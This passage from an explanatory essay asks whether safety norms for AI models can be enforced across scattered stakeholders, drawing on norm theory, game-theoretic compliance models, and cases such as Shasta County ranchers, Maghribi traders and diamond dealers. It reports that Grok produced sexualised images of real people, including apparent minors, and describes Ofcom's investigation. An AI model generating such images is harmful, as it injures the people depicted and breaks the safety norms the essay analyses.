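# Can shared safety norms for an AI model be enforced when its stakeholders are many, scattered and unlike each other?

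## What does it take to enforce a safety norm on an AI model?

An AI model is a computer program that has learned from large amounts of data how to produce text, images or computer code on request. The most capable general-purpose models at any given time, called frontier models, have users around the world. They can do serious harm, for instance by helping someone make a weapon or by turning a stranger's photograph into pornography. Governments and the public therefore expect companies to test a model before they release it and to report accidents, and they expect the model to refuse certain requests. Rules meant to prevent serious harm from a model are called safety norms. Some are written into law, while others exist only as public promises or common expectations.

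Enforcing a safety norm on an AI model raises the old problem of how to get people to keep a rule when they would gain by breaking it. Small communities often manage this without courts or police, because their members know one another, see what goes on and largely agree on what is wrong. An AI model's stakeholders, by contrast, are many, scattered and unlike each other. They include anyone who builds, sells, uses, regulates or is affected by the model. Among them are the developer, which trains the model, and the deployer, which puts it into a product or service and is often a different company.

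Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, gives an idea of the spread. xAI develops it and the social media platform X deploys it. Its other stakeholders include:

- the users who type requests, in many countries and languages;
- the people who appear in the pictures it makes, some of whom have never used it;
- businesses that build on the model, and the advertisers, payment firms and internet providers on which X depends;
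- xAI's staff, investors and rivals;
- outside researchers who monitor what the model produces;
- regulators such as Ofcom in Britain and the European Commission, and governments elsewhere.

Most of these parties will never deal with one another directly.

### Norms, sanctions and control

In *The Rules We Live By*, Cristina Bicchieri (2006) argues that a rule is a social norm in a population if enough members know that it exists and applies to their situation, and prefer to follow it on two conditions. They must expect enough other people to follow it, which she calls an empirical expectation, and believe that enough other people expect them to follow it, which she calls a normative expectation. For some people that second belief is enough. Others conform only if they also think that those who expect it of them may punish or reward them.

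The preference is therefore conditional, which distinguishes a norm from a private conviction or a written law. Bicchieri's example is a country where many people personally condemn corruption and the law forbids bribing officials, yet bribery is widespread and tolerated. Similarly, engineers at an AI company may sincerely believe in long safety tests and still cut them short because they expect every rival to do so and expect nobody to mind. Bicchieri also defines a norm relative to a population, so the same rule can be a norm among safety researchers but not among the investors who fund AI companies.

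A sanction is any penalty others impose on someone for breaking a norm, from disapproval to a fine. Scholars disagree about how closely norms are tied to sanctions. Bicchieri allows that people may follow a social norm that nobody enforces. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024), in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, include sanctions in their definition, calling a behaviour normative when a conventional pattern of approval and disapproval encourages it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) describes another view, that the main function of norms is to make people accountable to each other. For a company under commercial pressure, it seems prudent to assume that expectations alone will not be enough and that breaches must be penalised.

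That penalty can be informal or formal. Under informal control, other people enforce the norm through their opinion and private acts, such as gossip, exclusion and refusal to deal with the offender. Under formal control, an authorised body enforces it using written rules. Both often apply to the same offence, as when customers leave a company that a regulator is investigating.

Safety norms also differ in whether they govern the developer's conduct or the model's behaviour. A conduct norm might require the developer to test a model before release or report incidents, so it is clear who must comply. A behaviour norm might require the model to refuse to help with weapons, or to treat a contested political subject in a certain way. A model cannot pay a fine or lose a customer, so the sanction for what it does has to fall on the developer, the deployer or the user. Anyone can download, run and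 alter the trained parameters of an open-weight model, so the party who removed a safeguard may be someone the developer has never heard of.

Behaviour norms are also harder to agree on. Leibo and colleagues point out that people disagree about what a chatbot should say, and that the same person wants different things from it in different settings. A writing assistant for a fantasy game should be able to describe some kinds of violence that would be out of place in a kindergarten.

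### Four steps from breach to penalty

Enforcing any norm takes four steps, and if one fails, the offender goes unpunished. Someone has to see the breach, people have to judge that it is a breach, the news has to reach those who can punish it, and someone has to take on the burden of punishing.

One safety norm is that an image generator should not undress real people. Around the turn of 2026, X users were asking Grok to do this and posting the results, so outsiders could see and even count the breaches. According to Computer Weekly's *Ofcom begins investigation of explicit image generation on Grok*, the research group AI Forensics studied images using 50,000 tweets that mentioned Grok between 25 December and 1 January. The group found that 53% of the images showed people in "minimal attire". Of these, 81% showed people presenting as women, and 2% showed people who looked 18 or younger, as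 estimated by another AI model, Google's Gemini.

Few breaches of an AI safety norm are easy to see. Outsiders have nothing to notice when a user gets help with a weapon in a private chat or a company skips a test. Bicchieri observes that norms on private behaviour can keep vocal public support even when people often break them in private, because people infer compliance from whatever consequences they can see.

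The second step, judgement, was more contested. Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, thought the images of undressed people might amount to intimate image abuse or pornography, and the sexualised images of children to child sexual abuse material. Under the law, the platform has to decide whether a given item is illegal, while Ofcom decides whether the platform took appropriate steps to protect people in the UK (Mann, 2026, *Ofcom investigates X over Grok deepfakes*). Musk objected, writing on X that Britain was looking for an excuse to censor.

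News reached the authorities quickly. Ofcom contacted X on 5 January, gave it until 9 January to explain, and had opened a formal investigation by 12 January. The Decoder's *UK regulator investigates X over Grok AI's role in generating sexualized deepfakes* reports that the European Commission had by then ordered X to preserve its internal documents on Grok until the end of the year.

The fourth step was slower than the first three, which had taken less than three weeks. Ofcom has to gather evidence, issue a provisional decision if it finds a failure, and hear the company's answer before making a final decision. According to Mann, the company can then be fined up to £18 million or 10% of qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In the most serious cases, a court can order advertisers and payment firms to withdraw or internet providers to block the site. IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues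 Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reports that an investigation in June found such images still on Grok's platform despite the company's promise to improve. Ofcom (2026) was still publishing updates on the case in October, nine months after it began.

### Who pays for the punishment?

Ofcom investigates because the law gives it that job. Most stakeholders have no such duty. An advertiser that leaves X loses an audience, and a user who quits loses a service, while everyone benefits from a better-behaved Grok, including those who stayed. Each stakeholder can reasonably hope that somebody else will act. This is second-order free riding. Unlike first-order free riders, who break the rule, second-order free riders follow it and benefit from its enforcement but leave others to punish those who break it.

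Researchers usually study the problem with a public goods game, in which each player decides how much to pay into a common pool and all share the proceeds equally. Players who pay nothing do best, unless others punish them. But *Punishing second-order free riders before first-order free riders* notes that punishing takes effort and can provoke retaliation, so a cooperator who never punishes does better than one who does. *Group Cooperation without Group Selection* describes how non-punishers gradually displace punishers, until too few punishers remain to protect the group from players who pay nothing. The same paper compares punishment with withdrawing from cooperation, which protects the cooperator from exploitation but forfeits the benefits of cooperating. A customer boycott has this drawback, since the boycotters give up the product.

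Retaliation is a problem in practice as well as in theory. Wolitzky (2022), in *Cooperation in Large Societies*, gives the example of the auction site eBay, where buyers and sellers could rate each other. A study of transactions from 2006 and 2007 found that sellers disproportionately posted their ratings shortly after the buyer did, especially when both ratings were negative. A cheated buyer therefore had a reason not to post a negative rating. In 2008 eBay stopped letting sellers rate buyers in this way, probably in response.

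### The compliance condition

A simple game shows how much punishment it takes to enforce a norm. Two developers, A and B, each choose between testing a new model thoroughly and skipping the tests to release sooner. If both test, each gets 1. If both skip, each gets 0. If only one skips, it gets 1+G and its rival gets −L. G is the extra gain from skipping while the rival tests, and L is the rival's loss. In each cell below, A's payoff comes first.

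| | B tests | B skips |
|---|---|---|
| **A tests** | 1, 1 | −L, 1+G |
| **A skips** | 1+G, −L | 0, 0 |

This is the prisoner's dilemma. G and L are both positive, so skipping pays better whatever the other developer does, and two developers who reason this way end up with 0 each when they could have had 1. (Wolitzky adds the requirement that G be less than 1+L, which ensures that no lopsided outcome beats mutual cooperation in total.)

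Repetition changes the sum. Suppose the developers play the game in every period, and that a developer caught skipping loses the other's cooperation for good. Let q be the chance that a breach meets this punishment. The discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1, measures how much the next period counts against the present one. A developer that keeps the norm gets 1 in each period. One that breaks it gains an extra G now, and with probability q gets 0 where it would have had 1 in every later period. That lost stream is worth δ + δ² + δ³ + …, which adds up to δ/(1−δ). The breach does not pay if the gain is no larger than the expected loss:

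G ≤ qδ/(1−δ), or equivalently **G(1−δ) ≤ δq**.

This is the compliance condition. When q = 1, it reduces to the textbook case in Wolitzky's survey, where everyone observes every move. L drops out because it falls on the victim and does not affect the offender's choice.

Solving for δ gives δ ≥ G/(G+q). Suppose G = 1, so that cheating doubles the period's payoff. If punishment is certain, δ must be at least 0.5, and even a rather short-sighted company will comply. If only one breach in five is punished, q is 0.2 and δ must be at least 0.83. A larger gain from cheating also raises the threshold, to 0.91 when G = 2 and q = 0.2.

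q is the probability that all four steps of enforcement succeed. If each step succeeds two times in three, given that the earlier ones did, then all four succeed about one time in five, so q can be about 0.2 even when no single step is glaringly weak. Delay weakens enforcement further. If an offender collects G for nine periods before the penalty arrives, the condition becomes G(1−δ⁹) ≤ δ⁹q. With G = 1, δ must then be at least about 0.93 even when punishment is certain.

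The condition assumes a party that cares only about its payoffs. Bicchieri cites evidence that people sometimes obey norms with no obvious incentive to do so, so some developers may comply even when the condition is not met. Meeting the condition makes compliance possible but does not guarantee it. A developer that expects its rival to skip the tests every time does best to skip them too, however high δ and q are. This fits Bicchieri's account of norms, in which shared expectations turn a conflict of interest into a coordination problem, where each party will keep the rule as long as it expects the others to.

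Size, disagreement and organised opposition can each be read as lowering q. Size mainly affects the first and third steps. Wolitzky shows that when everyone sees everything, the required δ need not rise with the number of players, so large groups have trouble because of limits on what their members can observe. An inspector who can check only 20 of 100 developers in each period has at most a 0.2 chance of catching a given breach.

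Disagreement affects the second step. If a fifth of a company's customers consider its act a breach and leave, while the rest see nothing wrong, the company loses a fifth of its future business for certain. The expected loss is the same as from a one-in-five chance of losing all of it, so q is again effectively 0.2. Opposition can also affect the fourth step, when the offender's supporters make up its losses or retaliate against anyone who tries to punish it.

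## How does shared opinion control conduct in a small community?

### Stray cattle in Shasta County

In the foothills of Shasta County, in northern California, cattle often get through fences and eat the neighbours' grass. *Of Coase and Cattle* (Ellickson, 1986) draws on 73 interviews there with landowners, judges, lawyers, county officials and insurance adjusters about how people dealt with this. By law, owners in "closed range" had to pay for any damage their stray animals did, while those in "open range" usually owed nothing to a neighbour who had no proper fence. Most landowners knew which kind of range they lived in, but this did not affect how they handled a stray cow. Nearly all thought an owner should be responsible for his animals wherever they went.

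A breach is easy to see because the stray cow is standing in the victim's field and usually carries its owner's brand. The victim telephones the owner, and a good neighbour fetches the animal quickly, apologises and thanks the caller. Nobody asks for money over minor damage. Each side keeps a rough mental account of favours, which also covers water supply, fence repairs and the volunteer fire department, so a favour in one area can make up for damage in another. Cattle belonging to a rancher whom Ellickson calls Frank Ellis once ate hay worth $300 to $500. Ellis offered to replace it, but the victim declined, partly because he preferred to have Ellis in his debt.

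An owner who lets the account get too far out of balance first faces gossip. One resident spread the word that a cattleman had been impolite when he collected some strays, and got an apology. If gossip fails, victims may drive the cattle somewhere inconvenient or threaten to kill them. Six landowners told Ellickson that they had made such threats, and he learned of two people who had shot trespassing cattle, which is a crime in California. If that fails too, victims complain to county officials, then claim money, and finally sue. Court records and the memories of court clerks suggest that in most years nobody in the county sued over stray livestock.

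Ellis was one of the few people these methods did not work on, because he did not care what his neighbours thought of him. They guessed that he might care what other large ranchers thought and reported him to the Cattlemen's Association, but that failed too. The association's president explained that Ellis, who had arrived ten years earlier, had not been in the county all that long. One neighbour eventually sued him and settled for $400, which Ellis's insurer paid.

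The law also had an indirect use. The county's elected board could close open range, which cattlemen feared because a closure weakened their legal position when a car hit a cow. One board member usually responded to complaints by gathering the local ranchers and advising them to pressure the offender or risk a closure. *Beastly Neighbors*, a review of the book that grew out of *Of Coase and Cattle*, notes that Ellickson himself suggests in places that the law affects informal order.

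Karsten objects in *Cows in the Corn, Pigs in the Garden* that Ellickson wrongly models people as rational calculators. The interviews give this objection some support. Ranchers said it was not right to get free pasture at a neighbour's expense, and they were proud of not suing. But several also said things would balance out in the long run, which is close to the reasoning behind the compliance condition.

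### The Maghribi traders

Shasta's neighbours could see one another's fields. The Maghribi traders, a group of Jewish merchants in the eleventh-century Mediterranean, had to enforce honesty across the sea. They sent goods to distant ports, where agents sold them and passed on the proceeds. An agent could easily keep some of the money and claim that prices had been low.

Greif (1989), in *Reputation and Coalitions in Medieval Trade*, studied a group of medieval traders through the geniza documents, old papers from a synagogue in Cairo. He argues that the traders formed a coalition whose members hired one another as agents and refused to hire any member who had cheated. They constantly exchanged letters about prices, ships and each other's conduct, so they could check an agent's story against what others wrote from the same port. The letters also spread news of fraud. In about 1055, for example,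 traders accused Abun ben Zedaka, an agent in Jerusalem, of embezzlement, and merchants as far away as Sicily stopped dealing with him until he compensated the victim.

The compliance condition shows why it matters that others also stop dealing with a cheat. Suppose an agent works for ten merchants, who each provide a tenth of his income, and cheating one of them would gain him a whole period's income, so G is 1. If only the victim drops him, he loses a tenth of his future income, so q is effectively 0.1 and δ must be at least 0.91 to keep him honest. If all ten drop him, a δ of 0.5 is enough.

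Greif (1993), in *Contract Enforceability and Economic Institutions in Early Trade*, gives a reason for the other nine to join in even though the cheat has done them no harm. An agent stays honest because he has future work to lose. If other merchants already shun him, he has less to lose, so whoever hires him must pay him more to keep him honest. An agent with a clean record is cheaper, so merchants punish the cheat just by looking after their own money, which largely avoids second-order free riding. This works as long as they expect one another to go on shunning him.

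It also helped that the traders dealt with one another as equals. Reason's *Trading on Reputation* describes a dispute between two of them, Sumhun and Joseph, who could each be the merchant in one transaction and the agent in the next. A trader who cheated as an agent therefore had goods of his own in other people's hands.

Historians disagree about whether the coalition existed. In *Contract Enforcement, Institutions, and Social Capital*, Edwards and Ogilvie say that none of Greif's examples shows that it did, and that the traders used the formal legal system to enforce agreements with agents. The paper's earlier 2008 version also says that the Maghribis did business with outsiders. Greif rejected the criticism in *Contract enforcement and institutions among the Maghribi Traders* and again in *The Maghribi Traders: A Reappraisal?* (2012). He replied that many of the lawsuits his critics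 cite arose from other kinds of dealings, and that courts did little to keep overseas agents honest.

The two sides are closer than they seem. Edwards and Ogilvie accept that some of the traders formed a network of trusted associates, which helped to enforce contracts informally. They deny that the whole community punished cheats together, and they argue that it had effective courts. Since the evidence is a thousand years old and incomplete, the Maghribis are better as an illustration of how collective refusal could work than as proof that it did.

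### Diamond dealers

The modern diamond trade offers better evidence because its rules are in writing. According to Richman (2006), diamond merchants need strong enforcement because the trade works better when independent dealers can buy on credit, but diamonds are so valuable and so easy to carry and hide that selling them on credit is risky.

*Opting Out of the Legal System* (Bernstein, 1992) describes how the roughly 2,000 members of the New York Diamond Dealers Club controlled one another's conduct with little help from the courts. They closed deals with a handshake and the words "mazel u'broche" (luck and blessing). Anyone who joined had to agree to take disputes with other members to the club's arbitrators.

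Much cheating in this trade would normally go unseen. A broker might tell the seller that a buyer had offered $400 a carat when the real offer was $500, and keep the difference. Dealers therefore put the stone in an envelope, write the terms of the offer on the outside, and have the buyer sign across the seal. The seller can read the true offer and cannot show the stone to a rival bidder without breaking the seal.

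Fellow dealers, elected for two years, judge the disputes. Members brought about 150 a year, and an estimated 85% were settled at the compulsory conciliation stage. The arbitrators rely on trade custom and give no reasons. If the loser pays promptly, the club officially keeps the matter secret. If he has not paid within ten working days, it posts the decision and his photograph in the clubroom and informs the other diamond exchanges in a worldwide federation of twenty. The club can also suspend or expel him. Orthodox Jewish members also face the threat of a rabbinical court, which can ban a person from the Jewish community.

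This is formal control, though no state runs it, and the penalty depends on opinion. The photograph harms the dealer it shows because other dealers see it and stop trusting him. The club and its sister exchanges serve as an information intermediary, a body that records and passes on who has kept or broken the rules. This lets a dealer in New York learn about a default in a city where he knows nobody.

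### Shared pastures and water

Villages that share a pasture, a forest or an irrigation channel have a similar problem. Each household gains by taking more than its share, and if all of them do so they ruin the resource. Elinor Ostrom (1990), in *Governing the Commons*, compared communities that had managed such resources for generations with others that had failed. She found eight features that the long-lasting ones tended to have, which she called design principles:

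- clear boundaries around the resource and around the group that may use it;
- rules that suit local conditions, with benefits in proportion to what each user puts in;
- a say for most users in changing the rules;
- monitors who are users themselves or answer to the users;
- graduated sanctions, which start small and grow with the seriousness and frequency of the offence;
- cheap and quick ways to settle disputes;
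- a government that lets the users organise themselves;
- for large systems, small groups nested inside bigger ones.

In several of her cases, monitoring takes almost no extra effort. Farmers on some Spanish irrigation channels take water in turn, and the farmer who is waiting has a reason to watch the one before him, who would otherwise run over time. In the Swiss village of Törbel, a rule from 1517 forbids anyone to send more cows to the summer pasture than he can feed through the winter. The villagers count the cows anyway, to work out each family's share of the cheese. An official there could fine those who broke the rule and keep half the fine, which gave him a reason to enforce it.

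Ostrom suggests starting with small penalties because even a reliable member may be tempted to break a rule in a bad year, and a heavy fine could turn him against the whole arrangement. A light fine still lets him know that others noticed, and reassures him that they would notice anyone else who did the same. Bernstein found similar leniency in the American cotton trade, where a firm let down by its partner might refuse to deal with it for a set period, or spread a little negative gossip, and then resume cooperating. Despite this leniency, the trade's private legal system has lasted since the mid-1800s.

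The principles come from comparing cases after the fact, so they do not prove that any one feature caused a community to succeed. But the failures fit the pattern. At Bodrum and in the Bay of Izmir, two troubled Turkish fisheries in Ostrom's study, the fishermen had no clear limit on who could fish.

### Punishment and gossip in the laboratory

Experiments, unlike field studies, can show how the same people would behave if nobody could punish them. Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter (2002), in *Altruistic Punishment in Humans*, had 240 students play a public goods game in groups of four. Every student received 20 money units a round. Each unit paid into the pool earned 0.4 units for every member of the group, so it produced 1.6 units in total but cost the payer 0.6. If all four paid in everything, each finished the round with 32 units, but a student who paid in nothing while the others paid in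 everything finished with 44.

The students played six rounds with a chance to punish and six without. In the punishment rounds, they saw what each member had paid in and could spend one unit to take three from someone else. Spending four units cancelled the free rider's extra 12. The groups changed every round and no two students met again, so a punisher could not benefit if the offender improved.

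Even so, 84% of the students punished somebody at least once. In the last round without punishment, 59% contributed nothing. In the last round with it, 39% contributed all 20 of their units and 78% contributed at least 15. In an earlier experiment that Fehr and Gächter published in 2000, contributions came close to the maximum when the same four people stayed together and could punish one another.

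These results suggest that second-order free riding is less of an obstacle than it would be if everyone were purely selfish, since many people will pay to punish a stranger. But the experiment made punishment easy. The punisher paid a third of what the target lost, and the target did not know who had done it and could not retaliate. A rancher who shoots his neighbour's cow risks retaliation. In some cities, players of similar games also punish those who contribute the most.

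Gossip controls conduct with even less effort. *Gossip and Ostracism Promote Cooperation in Groups* (Feinberg, Willer and Schultz, 2014) reports an experiment in which 216 people played a public goods game, changing groups after every round. In one version, players could send a note about a former partner to that person's next group. In another, the next group could also vote to exclude someone from the round. Players readily passed on what they knew, and groups used it to keep out people who had behaved selfishly. Contributions rose as a result, partly because cooperators had less reason to fear exploitation. Players who returned after being excluded contributed about as much as those who had never been excluded, so exclusion also discouraged further selfishness, at least where the offender could return.

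### When informal control works

Repeated dealings are the most obvious thing these communities have in common. Neighbours who expect to share a fence for the next thirty years give a lot of weight to the future, so their δ is high. There is some evidence for this within Shasta County, where ranchers who let their herds loose in the mountains each summer had simpler and shorter relationships with the people whose land the cattle wandered onto, and were less careful about the norms.

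Shared opinion can lose its hold when people expect few future dealings with one another, as may have happened in the American whaling industry. Ellickson (1989), in *A Hypothesis of Wealth-Maximizing Norms*, examined how whalers settled who owned a whale that one ship had harpooned and another had caught. The captains came from a few small ports, met at sea and gossiped, and for more than a century American whalers settled their disputes almost without courts. The five reported American cases about whales taken at sea all came from the Sea of Okhotsk, off eastern Siberia, and in two of them both parties sailed from the same port. Nearly all concerned whales caught between 1852 and 1862, when the industry had begun to decline. Ellickson suggests that some captains saw the end coming and no longer thought it worth keeping the peace. He admits another possible explanation, which is that the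 whales in that sea were of a different kind and may have needed a different rule.

Information also has to be easy to get and reasonably accurate, and gossip can be wrong or malicious. The Diamond Dealers Club's notice boards carry letters from dealers who say others have spread baseless rumours about them. In one case a dealer accused another of stealing a stone, then remembered where he had put it. The arbitrators ordered the accuser to apologise publicly and give $50,000 to a Jewish charity. A community that relies on reputation needs a way to correct mistakes, or its members will punish innocent people.

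Agreement on what counts as a breach seems equally necessary, but the evidence for this is less clear. Deal, a historian of whaling, points out that Ellickson's theory depends on norms that all participants understand. In *The Judicial Invention of Property Norms* (2011), he argues that whalers in the Sea of Okhotsk had no universal rule about when a ship acquired a whale, and that a court misread their practice when it said they did. They used common sense to settle each dispute as it came up. They could do this because they knew one another, hunted side by side and needed to avoid long quarrels.

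If Deal is right, a common rule need not be exact as long as people accept a common way of settling what it leaves open. The diamond dealers similarly accept that the arbitrators may decide a complicated case, though they often cannot predict the decision and many settle for that reason. An AI model's stakeholders may also find it easier to agree on who should judge a disputed case than on the right answer to it.

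Punishment by exclusion works only if members have a lot to lose by leaving. About 80% of the rough diamonds that entered the United States passed through the hands of a club member, so a dealer outside the club was at a serious disadvantage. Yet the arbitrators preferred suspension to expulsion. A suspended dealer still hopes to come back and has a reason to pay, whereas an expelled one may feel he has nothing to lose and take the club to court. A community's most severe penalty can therefore end its influence over the offender. Newcomers have no standing to lose yet, so the club requires a member to vouch for any visiting dealer and take full financial responsibility for what the visitor does on the premises.

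None of these groups was fully independent of the state. New York's courts treat the dealers' agreement to arbitrate as binding and can enforce an award, Shasta's ranchers faced the threat of closed range, and Ostrom's villages needed governments that did not interfere with their rules. These cases therefore don't show that opinion alone can control conduct, even in a small community.

### Good for whom?

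A community can enforce a bad norm well, but Ellickson argues that close-knit groups tend to develop norms for everyday problems that maximise their members' total wealth. More exactly, these norms minimise the sum of the cost of making and enforcing deals and the value of the gains that members miss by failing to cooperate. He calls a group close-knit when its members have continuing relationships that give them the power and information to control one another informally.

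The whalers' rules seem to fit Ellickson's explanation. Off Greenland they hunted right whales, which are slow and docile, and a whale belonged to a boat as long as a line connected them. This rule was simple and caused few arguments. Sperm whales dive deep and fight hard, so a crew often had to cut the line to save the boat. Where sperm whales were the main catch, whalers tended to give the whale to the crew that had harpooned it first, provided that crew kept up the chase. This led to more disputes, but it rewarded the crew that had done the most dangerous work. Ellickson concedes that he came up with his explanation after he knew the facts, and Deal's findings cast doubt on how uniformly whalers followed any such rule.

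Posner (1996), in *Law, economics, and inefficient norms*, thinks that the norms of close-knit groups are likely to be inefficient under many plausible conditions. Members may lack information, bargain strategically or cling to a moral tradition that no longer suits their circumstances. A few legislators can change a statute, but changing a norm requires many people to alter their reactions, which they do more or less unconsciously and without meeting to agree on the change. Posner grants that norms have an advantage over statutes because everyone who lives under a norm helps to make it by approving or disapproving of what others do.

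That advantage does not extend to people outside the group. Whalers had good rules for dividing dead whales but none to limit how many they killed, so they emptied one hunting ground after another. Ellickson suggests that overhunting may even have suited the New England whalers, who feared that newcomers would take whatever they left. He accepts that norms that benefit a group's members may harm outsiders more than they help the members. AI developers could likewise keep a rule that suited all of them but harmed everybody else, such as not publicising each other's accidents.

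Ellickson also doubts that norms could have saved the whales. A workable quota required scientific knowledge of how whales breed and an international system for counting catches, and he thinks a trade association or a legal system would have handled both better. Deciding whether a developer has tested a model thoroughly enough is more like setting a whaling quota than noticing a cow in a field.

Communities can refuse to deal with people for many purposes besides enforcing honesty. After the Second World War, the Diamond Dealers Club refused to deal with Germans, and faced an antitrust suit over it in 1951. Communities have also enforced norms that injured their own members. For centuries, families in China bound their daughters' feet, crippling them, because a girl with natural feet had little chance of a good marriage. In *Ending Footbinding and Infibulation*, Gerry Mackie (1996) argues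 that this kept even parents who disliked the practice from abandoning it alone. He says it ended within a generation, after reformers persuaded families to pledge together not to bind their daughters' feet or let their sons marry women with bound feet.

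## How large can a group grow and still police itself?

The New York Diamond Dealers Club used arbitrators and a notice board to police about 2,000 merchants. Economists use the prisoner's dilemma to study how large a group can grow and still control its members in this way. In the usual set-up, N players meet in random pairs, play one round and move on to new partners. Each player sees what his current partner does but not what happens in other pairs. The payoffs are the same as in the example of the two AI developers. Each player gets 1 if both cooperate, G is a cheat's extra gain and L is his victim's loss.

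### Contagion among strangers

Suppose the players are also anonymous, so a victim cannot recognise the cheat if they meet again. *Social Norms and Community Enforcement* (Kandori, 1992) showed that such a group can still cooperate, even though each member knows only his own experience. *Lecture 16* (Pei, 2023) sets out the strategy. Everyone cooperates until a partner cheats him. From then on, the victim cheats everyone he meets, and they start doing the same, until nobody cooperates. The original cheat gains G at first, but before long he meets only people who cheat him back. If he cares enough about the future, this prospect deters him from cheating at all.

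While infected players are few, they rarely meet one another, so their number roughly doubles each period. At that pace, the infection takes about 10 periods to spread through a group of 1,000 and about 20 to spread through a million. The delay therefore grows with the logarithm of N, and Wolitzky's condition for contagion to deter cheating is that **(1−δ) log N** is small. Here 1−δ reflects how much each period of delay weakens the punishment, and log N reflects how many periods the delay lasts.

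The compliance condition gives a rough idea of how patient players must be. If we assume that G is 1 and that the cheat enjoys his extra gain until the infection has had time to reach everyone, δ must be at least about 0.93 in a group of 1,000 and 0.97 in a group of a million. If players could recognise one another but only the victim punished, the cheat would seldom meet him again, and δ would have to be 0.999 in the smaller group and 0.999999 in the larger. On this account, a group can grow enormously and still police its members.

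However, a threat deters only if people would carry it out, and it is doubtful that they would here. A player who has just met the first cheat knows that nearly everyone else is still cooperating. If he starts cheating too, he speeds up the collapse of a group that still benefits him, so he may do better to accept the loss and keep cooperating. Kandori's result holds when L is large, because a player then loses a lot by continuing to cooperate with partners who might cheat. Pei points out that L has to be implausibly large when N is large.

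Ellison (1994), in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Anonymous Random Matching*, solved this problem by making the punishment milder. After each period, a random signal that everyone can see, such as a public lottery draw, determines whether there is an amnesty, in which all players go back to cooperating. With the right odds of an amnesty, a player who has seen no cheating is just indifferent about starting it. A player who has seen some prefers to join in, because one more cheat makes less difference once cheating is already spreading. Ellison also showed that players can do without the signal by splitting play into, say, ten separate games, each played every tenth period, so that a breach in period 1 affects only periods 11, 21, 31 and so on.

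Such a group can also recover from an occasional mistake, whereas a single mistake ends cooperation permanently under Kandori's original strategy. Wolitzky adds that the recovery works if mistakes are rare enough for a group of a given size, but not if the group keeps growing while each member remains equally error-prone.

Contagion also relies on the fact that a player in a prisoner's dilemma gains in the short run by cheating. Punishing the next person he meets therefore benefits him, so second-order free riding is less of a problem. Customers lack this incentive. Pei considers buyers who meet a new seller in each period and can either trust the seller or walk away. A buyer who has received shoddy goods is supposed to punish by distrusting the next seller, but that seller is almost certainly honest, so the buyer would only miss a good purchase. A hospital let down by one AI developer likewise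 has little reason to stop buying from the others. Deb and González-Díaz later found an elaborate solution for large groups. Buyers ignore every breach during a long opening phase and react only afterwards, when they can assume that many others are about to do the same.

People may also doubt that others will cooperate. In *Group size and cooperation among strangers*, Duffy and Xie (2016) had people play a prisoner's dilemma in groups that changed at random every round. Some knew they were playing only with robots that followed Kandori's strategy. They cooperated more when each round brought more players together, as the theory predicts, because cheating then spreads to more people at once. But cooperation fell significantly as humans replaced the robots, which Duffy and Xie attributed to uncertainty about what other people would do. In an earlier experiment by Duffy and Ochs, pairs who stayed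 together developed a norm of cooperation as they gained experience, but anonymous strangers did not.

### A few members who never cooperate

Ellison worried less about mistakes than about a "crazy" player who always cheats and so restarts the infection after every amnesty. *Do a Few Bad Apples Spoil the Barrel?* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2020) models a large group in which some members never cooperate, whatever the consequences, and nobody knows exactly how many there are. If the group is anonymous and its members cannot talk to one another, cooperation all but disappears, however patient the other members are.

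The reason is that an anonymous group can punish a cheat only by cooperating less with everyone. With G = L = 1, a player who always cheats earns at least twice as much as the cooperators around him. To keep an ordinary player from joining the cheats, one extra cheat must therefore cut everyone's payoff by at least half. If this had to hold for any number of cheats, the payoff could be at most 1 with no cheats, 1/2 with one, 1/4 with two, and about a thousandth with ten.

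It only has to hold on average, though, across the numbers the players think possible. If they knew there were exactly 25 cheats, they could cooperate until they saw signs of a 26th. Sugaya and Wolitzky expect, but have not proved, that patient players could then do well. By their formula, cooperators in a group of 1,001 with 25 cheats would earn about 0.95 each, close to the full 1. But if the number could be anything from 15 to 35, the players have no obvious point at which to stop, and one more cheat makes hardly any difference to what the others do.

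Sugaya and Wolitzky use a quantity Δ to measure how much one more cheat stands out. Take a player who is willing to cooperate, and list the probability of each possible number of never-cooperators among the others. Then shift the whole list up by one, as if he had become one of them. Δ is the largest gap between the two lists in the probability they give to any set of numbers. (Statisticians call this the total variation distance.) It is 1 if the lists do not overlap at all and close to 0 if they are almost the same. The average payoff of those willing to cooperate then has an upper limit:

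average payoff ≤ **[(1+G) / min{G, L}] × Δ**

where min{G, L} is the smaller of G and L.

For example, suppose that each member of a group of a million has an independent 1 in 40,000 chance of being a never-cooperator, so the expected number is 25. The probability that there are 25 or fewer is about 55%. Adding one more never-cooperator lowers this to about 47%, and no other set of possible counts gives a wider gap, so Δ is about 0.08. For a fairly large expected number n̄, Δ is approximately 1/√(2πn̄), which also gives 0.08. With G = L = 1 the first factor is 2, so the average payoff is at most about 0.16, or 16% of what full cooperation would bring.

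The limit is about 74% if the expected number is one, and 8% if it is 100. Actual payoffs may be lower, since Sugaya and Wolitzky do not know whether a group can reach the limit.

One remedy is to split into smaller groups. Let ε be the chance that a member never cooperates. If a single such member ruins a group, as happens under Kandori's strategy when players are patient, a group of N survives with probability (1−ε)^N. Suppose also that the gains from belonging to a group that survives grow in proportion to its size. The expected gain is then proportional to N(1−ε)^N, which is greatest when N is about 1/ε. With ε at 1%, the best size is about 100, which gives a value of about 37. A group of 50 is safer but offers less, and its value is about 30. The value for a group of 200 is about 27, because a group that large usually contains a member who never cooperates. For a group of 1,000, it is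 less than 0.1.

Better strategies than Kandori's would raise the best group size, but Sugaya and Wolitzky calculate that it would still be of the order of 1/ε. With G = L = 1 it would be about 2/ε, or 200 in the example. The best size rises as members become more trustworthy, but past a certain point more patience doesn't raise it, so even very patient people may have good reason to keep their group small.

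### Names and blacklists

Most people and companies can recognise those they deal with, so they can punish a cheat without harming anyone else. In the simplest case, each pair acts only on its own history, and a victim never cooperates with the cheat again. A bad member then spoils only his own relationships. But this works only if (1−δ)N is small, where N is the size of the group and δ is the players' discount factor. This means each pair must meet often relative to how quickly the players discount the future.

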